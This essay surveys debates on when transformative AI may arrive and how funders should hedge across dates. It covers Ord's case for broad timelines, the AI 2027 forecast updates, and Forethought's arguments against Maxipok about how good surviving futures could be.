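Both think the future looks best if AI arrives around 2035. They mark 2027 down mainly because rapid change makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and 2045 mainly because they expect authoritarian countries, especially China, to have more influence by then. (The first author's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, which doesn't change the order.)

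On these numbers, preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 29% or 54% more than preventing one in 2027. Leaving aside which date is more likely, a person should concentrate on 2027 only if she can reduce the risk by that much more in 2027 than in 2035. According to the note, experienced researchers who can start today can probably do this, but funders probably can't, because few projects could use tens of billions of dollars well at short notice.

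Funders also gain from waiting because the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years of that growth would make it two to six times as large. The note therefore recommends that funders who want to prevent a takeover focus on dates nearer 2035. For work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, it tentatively recommends dates ten or more years away, when the chance of having avoided a takeover should be higher.

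The estimates are fragile. The two authors' absolute numbers differ by a factor of about four, and they admit that on another day they might have rated the 2027 future highest. The point about the product still holds, though, and the usual argument for early arrival leaves it out. Greenblatt partly anticipates it. The objection he finds most sympathetic is that a large share of effort should go to improving the future beyond mere survival, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but says he is very uncertain.

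### Ord's case for a wide distribution

Most public arguments about timelines have two sides, short and long. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nearly everyone should adopt a wide distribution over dates instead of joining either side, because experts persistently disagree.

Well-informed people disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. In early 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Mechanize's Ege Erdil had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that a forecaster who settles on a narrow range of years must think well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly, although an equally good forecaster should do so about half the time.

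In practice this means blending forecasts. If someone trusts two experts equally because he has no good way to tell which is better, and one gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2032 while the other gives 10%, he should give 45%. Greenblatt has talked to many people with different views and says deferring to them makes his distribution only a little wider and its median somewhat later.

Ord's other reason is that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is famous for short timelines. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10% chance on either side.

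Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a similar shape but is even wider, with the median of 2038 and the interval of 3 to 100 years given earlier. Large surveys produce similar distributions. In 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecast times became about 30% shorter between the two surveys, but the group's 80% intervals still ran from years to centuries.

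No single number describes such a wide distribution well. If Kokotajlo had told a minister "four years", she would probably have taken that to mean three to five. Ord thinks that if she understood the whole curve, she would say Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. He admits that her summary undersells the forecast but considers it better than "four years".

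Ord then warns that officials might misuse the uncertainty in two ways. They might pick whichever date suits them, as long as some expert finds it credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or they might wait for the experts to agree, but the uncertainty will probably last until the events are under way, when only crude emergency measures will be left.

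### What is lost by planning for the likeliest term

Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term to show how widely the possible dates vary. The distribution gives a 28% chance that AI of this kind arrives in the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for all later terms together. A planner who prepares only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

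The size of that loss depends on how quickly each extra unit of money adds less effect. Suppose a foundation has 100 units to spend on four programmes, each of which helps only if AI arrives in a different one of the four periods. Suppose also that a programme's effect is the square root of its budget, so doubling the effect takes four times the money.

| How the foundation divides its money | Effect if AI arrives in the current term (28%) | Next term (35%) | Term after next (13%) | Later (24%) | Expected effect |
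|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the next term | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Best division (about 28, 45, 6 and 21 units) | 5.3 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

If the foundation puts all its money on the most likely term, it achieves a third less than it would with the best division. Dividing the money equally does nearly as well as the best division, so spreading the money matters much more than getting the proportions exactly right.

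But if twice the money always had twice the effect, the foundation should put all its money on the next term. That would give an expected 35 units, compared with 25 for equal shares. Ord's conclusion therefore depends on diminishing returns. These are common in research, where the tenth team on a problem usually adds less than the first. They matter less to one person, who can't split her career four ways. She can still choose work that the community has too little of, and much of Ord's advice is about this shared portfolio.

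Ord does want that portfolio to favour early arrival more than the probabilities alone would suggest, because the world will be least prepared then. He also judges plans by expected value throughout. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), which introduces his later interview with Wiblin, lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact among the mistakes he sees people make.

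### Projects that take years

After finishing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord thought there was no time to write another, because a book needs about five years to have much effect. The author must plan it, find a publisher and write it, and then wait for it to come out and for people to read it. He now thinks he overestimated the problem. If a project needs T years and would be worth V if it finished in time, then

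expected value = V × (1 − chance that AI arrives within T years)

Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its value. Greenblatt's estimate of 50% within five years would leave the book with half its value, though that estimate is for the automation of AI research rather than for transformative AI.

The decision depends on how the book compares with a quicker project. Ord's interval implies a 10% chance of arrival within three years, so a three-year project keeps 90% of its value, and a five-year project has to be only about 13% better to be the right choice. On Greenblatt's figures, a project lasting two and a half years keeps 75% of its value, and a five-year project has to be 50% better.

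The formula slightly overvalues slow projects, since it treats a book as having its whole effect on the day the five years end. Suppose instead that the book's benefits come steadily over the following five years, and that AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving in each five-year period if it hasn't arrived already. The book then keeps about 72% of its value. The 28% loss is still modest compared with the differences between good and mediocre projects.

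Ord adds that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable and so favours quick projects. In some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Suppose a book would be worth 100 units if finished in time and a quick research project would be worth 60. The risk of lateness lowers the book's expected value to 80, which is still more than 60. But if neglect makes work done now worth one and a half times as much, the quick project is worth 90, more than the book.

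A book worth three times as much as the alternative would still be the better choice after both corrections. Ord notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

He thinks people who work on transformative AI undervalue several kinds of slow work:

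- founding a research field, an organisation or a movement
- foundational research, books and doctorates
- changing career, or rising through a large organisation or a government
- training promising students in AI safety or governance

Some of these grow by compounding. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", but hundreds of people now work in that field.

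Ord chose these examples after they had succeeded, and many movements and research fields never grow. His examples show how large the gains from slow work can be, but not how common such gains are.

Forethought adds its own examples. Supporting a candidate for state office makes more sense if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, when she may hold a more powerful post. Building up AI safety research in China also takes a long time, and it matters more if China has a better chance of leading when AI arrives. If AI arrives early, it makes more sense to make detailed plans using existing methods and to invest in today's leading AI companies, which rivals might overtake by 2035.

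### A different world

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the US president and the leading companies will probably be the same as now, and the technology will be similar. Ord suspects its arrival would then look something like *AI 2027*, with a company recklessly letting AI improve itself. Much more could change by 2035. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. He suggests that by 2035 an investment bubble could collapse and ruin today's leading companies, American export controls could push China into building a strong chip industry, and unemployment could change what voters demand.

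Longer timelines therefore favour plans that don't depend on today's details. Ord recommends being more open to policies that are politically impossible now, spending less time on daily AI news, and being less willing to compromise one's values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments. He would also avoid statements that will look foolish if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

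Greenblatt can reply that all this supports his case. If nobody can say what 2035 will look like, work designed for it will often turn out not to fit, whereas planners know a good deal about 2028. This reply is strongest against detailed plans for 2035, such as a draft law for agencies that may no longer exist. It is much weaker against training people or building institutions, because people and institutions can adapt when circumstances change.

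### Whether people hedge enough

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do much more to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that AI safety professionals have the opposite problem and may be betting on early arrival, not just hedging against it. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what they are all doing.

One objection to Ord's essay is that these specialists also neglect the possibility that AI arrives early. Many of them study problems other than alignment, such as how to share power or wealth after AI has transformed the economy, and their research would take years to produce results. Their reports almost never explain how anyone would solve these problems if AI came in two years. On this view, the best response may be to pause AI development, so more people should work on delaying AI and relatively fewer on solving alignment before it arrives.

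The two sides are partly counting different things. Ord says there are many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, whereas the objection is about what researchers have planned for. Someone can talk constantly about AI arriving in 2028 while doing research that won't be useful until 2033. It would help settle this to survey current projects, asking researchers when they expect each project to have its effect and what would remain useful if AI came first.

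Greenblatt thinks work on early arrival generally does little harm if AI turns out to come late. Critics answer that AI companies use the belief in early arrival to justify building powerful AI quickly. This criticism applies more to racing to build AI than to the safety research Greenblatt mainly has in mind, but a funder who spreads the message that AI is imminent can't control who acts on it.

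### How AI 2027 has fared so far

A detailed scenario has the advantage that people, including its authors, can compare it with events as they happen and estimate how fast those events are moving relative to its timeline. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

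| Subject | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

In the story, AI goes from full automation of programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the pace of 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for that, they get mid-2028 to mid-2030.

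The 65% depends on how they average. They grouped the predictions into categories so that seven separate forecasts about computing power wouldn't dominate the result. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and progress on the median prediction was 84% of the expected pace. They also graded their own predictions, and concede that some were easy. Describing how companies train chatbots, for example, required no foresight because companies already did it that way.

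By mid-2026 the estimate had risen. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. The story's early-2026 chapter, about automated coding, had held up well, but a later chapter, "China Wakes Up," had not. They saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority.

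All of this evidence tests only the early part of the scenario. It supports the predictions about how fast AI improves at programming and earns money, but it can't yet support those about a runaway acceleration in 2027 or AI seizing control, which are what make early arrival seem so urgent.

### Whether the forecasts have converged

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The table gives their median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row is approximate because the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports only that these medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

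| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | 4 |

The figures Ord used in March 2026 were thus out of date within weeks. The main cause was evidence from METR, which measures the length of programming tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time this length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the task length he considers necessary for an "automated coder" from three years to one. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved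 from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

For the mid-2026 update, the forecasters added two other ways of dating the automated coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In its simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate, so the waiting time is

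t = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

Today's uplift is hard to measure. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 on average. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound. If his other two estimates stay the same, an uplift of 4 gives a wait of 13 months, and an uplift of 1.04 gives a wait of 44 months.

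All three methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple model before setting his uplift estimates. Halstead thought the combined model was overconfident, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

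The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Anyone who expects laws or pauses to cause real delay would therefore need later dates and a wider range, since nobody knows how long the delays would last.

The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts shrank a great deal before *AI 2027* came out and has not shrunk since. A reader of the mid-2026 update noted that Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away and asked why the two still hadn't converged. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The four-year gap matters more as the earlier date approaches, because by Kokotajlo's date Lifland would still expect years left to prepare.

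Other forecasters remain much further apart. In July 2026, Ord still thought transformative AI was probably about a decade away. Erdil's median of 2045 is about 16 years later than Kokotajlo's, although they are forecasting slightly different milestones. Ord noted in March that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's earlier since 2023, which narrowed the gap between them.

More data may not narrow the range of dates soon. The AI Futures Project said that another year of evidence should, on average, reduce its uncertainty. But if progress is slower than expected, the probability moves into later years and spreads out, so a forecaster can learn a lot and end up less certain of the date. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of the year it would be hard to say with high confidence whether the acceleration they had described would begin in 2027.

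## Whether the long-run future has two likely outcomes or many

Many people who try to improve the long-run future picture it as either a disaster or something very good, like the two endings of *AI 2027*. They conclude that the only thing worth working on is which of the two happens. Others think that civilisations that avoid disaster could still differ enormously in how good they are, which would give funders much more to work on.

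### Bostrom's rule

In 2003 Bostrom argued that utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk should put reducing existential risk above everything else. He also turned the view that the future has two likely outcomes into a rule of thumb called Maxipok: people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues against this rule.

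Human extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, and so would a takeover by an AI that kept some humans alive. Under Maxipok, people should try to avoid all of these, but differences among the remaining outcomes don't count, so a barely acceptable future ranks equal to the best possible one.

Beckstead objected in 2013 that the size of the future doesn't by itself justify this rule. If trillions of people may live after us, preventing extinction is enormously valuable, but so is anything that makes all those lives slightly better. When survival is nearly certain, making the whole future 1% better is worth about as much as lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. To count for that much, the improvement has to last a very long time and be one that wouldn't have happened anyway.

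In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom granted that the rule depends on what the likely futures look like. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if those futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously from bad to good.

### Steps and slopes

The disagreement is easier to see on a graph whose horizontal axis ranks all possible futures from worst to best, from the 0th percentile to the 100th, and whose vertical axis shows the value of each. If the only possible outcomes are extinction and utopia, the graph is a step. Someone as pessimistic about AI as Yudkowsky would put the step far to the right. If extinction is unlikely but surviving civilisations vary a great deal, the graph is a slope. It could also stay at zero for the worst third of futures and then rise steadily.

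Suppose value jumps from 0 to 100 at the 50th percentile on the step, and rises evenly from 0 to 100 on the slope. The average value is 50 in both cases. A project that moves every future in the better half up by two percentiles raises the average by about 1 on the slope, but has no effect on the step because those futures already have a value of 100. A project that moves only the futures between the 49th and 50th percentiles up by two percentiles raises the average by 1 on the step, because those futures jump from 0 to 100, but by only 0.02 on the slope.

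*Beyond Existential Risk* gives the name Dichotomy to the assumption that the graph is a step. Nearly all possible futures have a value either near zero or near some high figure, and nothing anyone does can produce a future in between. To show why Maxipok needs this assumption, the paper splits the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids one. Write b for doing nothing useful and x for the action. Then

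benefit = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the benefit from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit from making the surviving future better. Following Maxipok is safe only if the best actions get almost all their benefit from the first term.

The paper's main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could build weapons that kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently reduce moral and cultural diversity and tighten control over citizens, making the future 5% less valuable. If there are no other risks, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, but following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government.

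If the initial risk were 10%, the government would be worth having despite that downside. Maxipok would then give the right answer, but without taking the downside into account.

### Whether surviving futures are about equally good

One defence of Dichotomy is that value has a ceiling. In a "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people, all very happy and free, live in peace on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose. Most people wouldn't trade this future for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If it is already close to the ceiling, many other surviving civilisations may get close too.

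The ceiling on how good a future can be would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but well above the present world, or there would be little reason to care so much about the long run. Badness probably has no limit either, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. If that is right, bad futures can differ enormously, and making them less bad could matter as much as preventing extinction.

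If the future's value has a ceiling but no floor, it looks doubtful that survival is good at all. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If common-sense utopia is near the ceiling, filling them all with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as utopia is good. Even a tiny chance of that would outweigh everything good about survival, a conclusion that no defender of Maxipok wants to reach.

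The opposite defence is that the best uses of matter and energy are thousands of times better than nearly all the others. If so, civilisation either devotes itself to the best use or ends up with almost nothing by comparison. Some evidence about human experience supports this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. The paper takes no position on the question.

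Even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than the alternatives, civilisation might divide its resources among different uses. Suppose a group that uses its galaxies in the best way controls 30% of them, and everyone else produces almost nothing of value. The future would then achieve about 30% of its possible value. A treaty that raised the group's share to 31% would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe. This is the strongest objection to Dichotomy, because it requires only lasting disagreement among groups that each keep some territory.

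Uncertainty also counts against relying on Dichotomy. Someone who thinks the graph is equally likely to be a step or a slope should expect some benefit from improving futures in which humanity survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* concedes that if far more is at stake when the graph is a step, that possibility could dominate the calculation even for someone who thinks it unlikely.

### A small target

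MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think most surviving civilisations would fall far short of the best. Their 2025 paper *No Easy Eutopia* defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future at least 50%.

They measure value by gambles. A future has half the value of a near-best one if a fair person would be indifferent between getting it for certain and tossing a coin between the near-best future and extinction. Their view therefore implies that a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than getting any one of many seemingly wonderful futures for certain. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious.

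Their main reason is that one serious mistake could waste most of what a rich and peaceful civilisation might achieve. Past societies kept slaves and subjugated women, and most people did not see this as a catastrophe. Future societies will face stranger choices, and people with reasonable moral views disagree about which option would be the mistake.

| Choice | Possible mistake | Opposite mistake |
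|---|---|---|
| Status of digital minds | People own them, and vast numbers live much worse than they could | They get full voting rights, outnumber humans and displace human values |
| What makes a life good | Beings feel constant bliss but have no friendship, knowledge or growth | People live rich, varied lives but forgo far greater happiness |
| Size of the population | A small, very happy population leaves most resources unused | A vast population lives lives that are barely good |
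| Distant star systems | People leave them empty | People settle them and spread suffering or destroy nature |

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of such factors. If there are five and civilisation scores 80% on each, the future is worth 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the best possible future. A civilisation that scores 100% on four factors and 5% on the fifth gets only 5%. If the scores were averaged instead, both civilisations would get about 80%. The range of futures that count as great therefore depends heavily on whether failure on one factor really spoils the rest. Someone who thinks a world without beauty could still be mostly great should expect that range to be wider.

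A future with only a small fraction of the best possible value could still contain a great deal of value. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, part of a week the Effective Altruism Forum devoted to these essays in April 2026, Moorhouse warned against imagining such futures as barren. Even without its suffering, the present world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

### Whether later generations would find the target

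A rare outcome can be likely if people aim for it. Almost no arrangement of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers design them to. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. If so, Dichotomy could hold even though few physically possible futures are near-best.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines the reasons for expecting this. People already agree on a lot, including the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values achievement both want hospitals now, but they may want very different worlds once technology can give each of them exactly what they value.

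Moral progress offers some hope too, since most societies have abolished slavery and many have extended rights to women. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people naturally judge history by the values it gave them, and that those values might have turned out differently. Many reforms also came about because the victims protested and organised, but chickens can't do that, and designers could create digital minds that never complain.

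Future people may have superintelligent advisers, which could correct many factual and logical errors. But people would still have to ask for moral advice and act on it. Politicians today usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, not whether the goals are mistaken.

Great wealth might make people more generous, because a person soon runs out of useful things to buy for herself. But some selfish wants have no obvious limit, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, so at a 5% return they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their capital. They give about $50 billion, or 6% of that.

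Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not morality is objective. If there is an objective moral truth, it may seem alien, and people may ignore it or avoid learning it. If there isn't, people who start with different values have little reason to agree on the details, and the details matter when the target is small. Some readers of their drafts thought that even a world dictator would probably work out what was good and pursue it. He would have to look for the answer, accept it and care about it more than about his other aims.

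Civilisation might reach a mostly-great future without general agreement if groups trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade helps much less if both groups want every galaxy for different purposes. It also allows extortion, since one group could threaten to create something another finds terrible.

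After considering these arguments, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5% to 10% of that of the best feasible future. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, his estimate was below 1%. An estimate that can change this much through argument alone is a weak basis for precise calculations, but all of these figures leave a lot of room for improvement.

### How this century's choices could last

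Improving futures in which civilisation survives is worthwhile from a long-run perspective only if the improvements last. Lock-in is a state that is very hard to leave once reached. Path dependence is a weaker condition in which earlier events affect where civilisation ends up, even if nothing is yet permanent.

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways lock-in could happen this century. One is an AI that enforces a constitution. Human officials die and change their minds, but an AI can store copies of itself in many places and compare them with the original to check that its goals haven't changed. The other is the division of space. If a group that holds a star system can defend it against much stronger attackers, the initial division might last indefinitely.

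A less permanent event can matter if it lasts until one of these mechanisms becomes available. A dictator who expects to hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then gain an AI that keeps his regime in place forever.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He therefore expects events this century to settle much of how good the future will be. He isn't confident that they will, but thinks it is likely enough to justify work on them.

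An event can settle the future without improving its expected value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that MacAskill gives no evidence that these events would change that value in a predictable direction. Suppose a coming dictator is equally likely to make the future worth 20 or 80. His rise settles the outcome but leaves the expected value at 50. A funder needs some reason to think she can make the better outcome more likely, or that keeping power divided would lead to a future worth more than 50.

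Expecting the effects of everything except extinction to fade eventually, as some people do, is not an adequate defence of Maxipok. An AI that killed everyone could found its own civilisation, and human-originating civilisation would then continue. To be consistent, someone who holds this view would have to give up the usual long-run argument for preventing AI takeover.

Funders who don't know which outcome to favour can try to delay lock-in. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, similarly began under temporary agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. MacAskill warns that many of his proposals may prove misguided or even harmful.

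### Survival multiplied by value

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares the two kinds of work with a simple product:

expected value = chance of survival × value of the future given survival

Survival here means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. The best feasible future has a value of 1. The table shows how much civilisation would gain by raising either factor to 1 while the other stayed the same.

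| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Expected value now | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

The top row is close to MacAskill's view. On those numbers, perfecting the value of surviving futures would achieve 36 times as much as guaranteeing survival. Someone who expects strong convergence after survival would choose a row like the middle one, where guaranteeing survival achieves more than twice as much as perfecting value. Perfecting the lower of the two factors always achieves more, so the answer depends largely on how much convergence one expects.

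No funder can raise either factor to 1, however. In the top row, one extra percentage point of survival is worth 0.001 and one extra percentage point of value is worth 0.008, so the advantage of working on value is a factor of 8 rather than 36. That advantage disappears if the same money buys more than eight times as many percentage points of survival as of value.

The table leaves out tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would achieve. MacAskill considers it the strongest argument against his position, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority.

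He adds that a world that barely avoids extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average and saving it less valuable. If such worlds had a value of 0.05 instead of 0.1, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth half as much.

The product also doesn't show how value is distributed across futures. A value of 0.1 given survival could mean that every surviving future is worth 0.1, or that one in ten is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. In the second case the future has two likely outcomes, but most of the worthless futures involve survival. Bostrom could call those futures existential catastrophes, since they permanently waste humanity's potential, and Maxipok would then recommend work on values and institutions too. Part of the dispute is therefore about how broadly to define a catastrophe. The world government example doesn't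 depend on that definition, because a 5% loss is not drastic in any ordinary sense.

### Doubts about what anyone can do

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) are very uncertain about attempts to improve values or institutions permanently. Talented people have tried to change both for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions. A better constitution or moral code may not last, whereas extinction is clearly permanent. They also doubt that anyone can estimate the value of such work objectively.

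MacAskill thinks work on improving futures in which humanity survives is neglected. This seems to contradict them, but each claim can be true of different projects. Millions of people promote democracy or their religion, but very few work on who should own other star systems.

In the April discussion, one critic questioned Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison of reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island. He agreed that the island is small, but since they expect civilisation to miss it, he would rather improve the ship so that it reliably reaches better waters. This objection matters most to people with a fixed idea of utopia, and MacAskill thinks committing to one now would be a great mistake. His nearer goal is "viatopia", which in practice is quite close to improving the ship: a state in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish and society can still choose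 between many futures.

Another participant thought space governance looked hopeless, because countries sign few treaties and a dominant power could ignore them. Moorhouse agreed that people shouldn't expect binding treaties to hold, but thought other policies were worth investigating. He didn't consider space governance the next big cause for effective altruism. The same participant argued that future beings may differ so much from us that we should expect their world to be neutral rather than good. Moorhouse replied that someone could still trust the processes that shape the future to arrive at what is valuable, or expect to secure what they value through trade. He granted that the essays make such views harder to hold.

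The participants also discussed whether to pause AI development now, to gain time for work on values. One favoured an international pause in about two years, arguing that more capable AI could then help with the research and make the pause perhaps ten times as useful. This depends on being able to arrange a pause later, and the same participant supported efforts to make that possible.

### How many kinds of work each view supports

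Longtermism is, roughly, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal version from an expansive one. Minimal longtermism is only the claim that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct much more effort to existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism is the claim that there are many very different ways to improve the far future, that they matter in nearly every decision, and that this would still be true even if the world spent vastly more on them.

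Someone who expects two outcomes might seem committed to the minimal version, but many kinds of work can make catastrophe less likely.

| Kind of work | Does it help if there are only two outcomes? | Greaves and Tarsney's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Making dangerous technologies safer | Yes | Strong case |
| Better health systems, forecasting and relations between great powers | Yes, by lowering the risk of catastrophe | Highly plausible for at least some of it |
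| Investing money for later philanthropists | If they spend it on preventing catastrophe | Plausible |
| Faster economic growth | Only if it lowers the risk, which is unclear | Unconvinced, since it may just bring the same plateau sooner |
| Settling space | If never leaving Earth counts as a catastrophe | Plausible |
| Better values and institutions | Where they lower the risk | Very uncertain |

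Some of this work can be as ordinary as improving health systems. More than half of countries fall short of the minimum international standards for detecting and responding to disease. Greaves and Tarsney find it convincing that bringing them all up to standard would save more lives per dollar in expectation than bed nets, even counting only the reduced risk of extinction.

If there are many possible outcomes, every row of the table could also matter for its effect on surviving futures. But a wider range of outcomes doesn't guarantee a wider range of useful projects. A funder could believe that surviving civilisations vary enormously, find no reliable way to influence which one comes about, and so fund much the same work as a supporter of Maxipok.

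How much money this work deserves is a separate question. Greaves and Tarsney imagine a world that spends 0.001% of its income on reducing existential risk. They assume that each doubling of spending on risk reduction adds the same benefit as the previous doubling, and likewise for spending on present consumption. If an extra dollar for risk reduction does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the world should spend about 0.25% of its income on risk reduction. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the figure is about 71%. Greaves and Tarsney report that some longtermists put the ratio at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more, and consider this whole range reasonable.

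## Choosing a strategy without agreed probabilities

Longtermists' estimates of how much good it does to reduce existential risk can differ by a factor of a thousand. A foundation can average them, but the result depends mostly on how much weight each one gets, and people don't agree on how to set the weights.

Some researchers look for a strategy that would hold up in many possible futures, rather than trying to identify the most likely future. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) applied this idea to planning for a whole century in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a report from the American research institute RAND. They wanted planners to spend less effort predicting the long-term future and more on working out which actions today would serve our long-term interests.

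In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 well-known commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission. Another expected people to consider three hours a long day's work. Some of the 74 turned out to be good forecasters, but a reader in 1893 had no way to tell which. A plan that worked under most of the forecasts would have had a better chance than a plan built on any single one, which would probably have failed.

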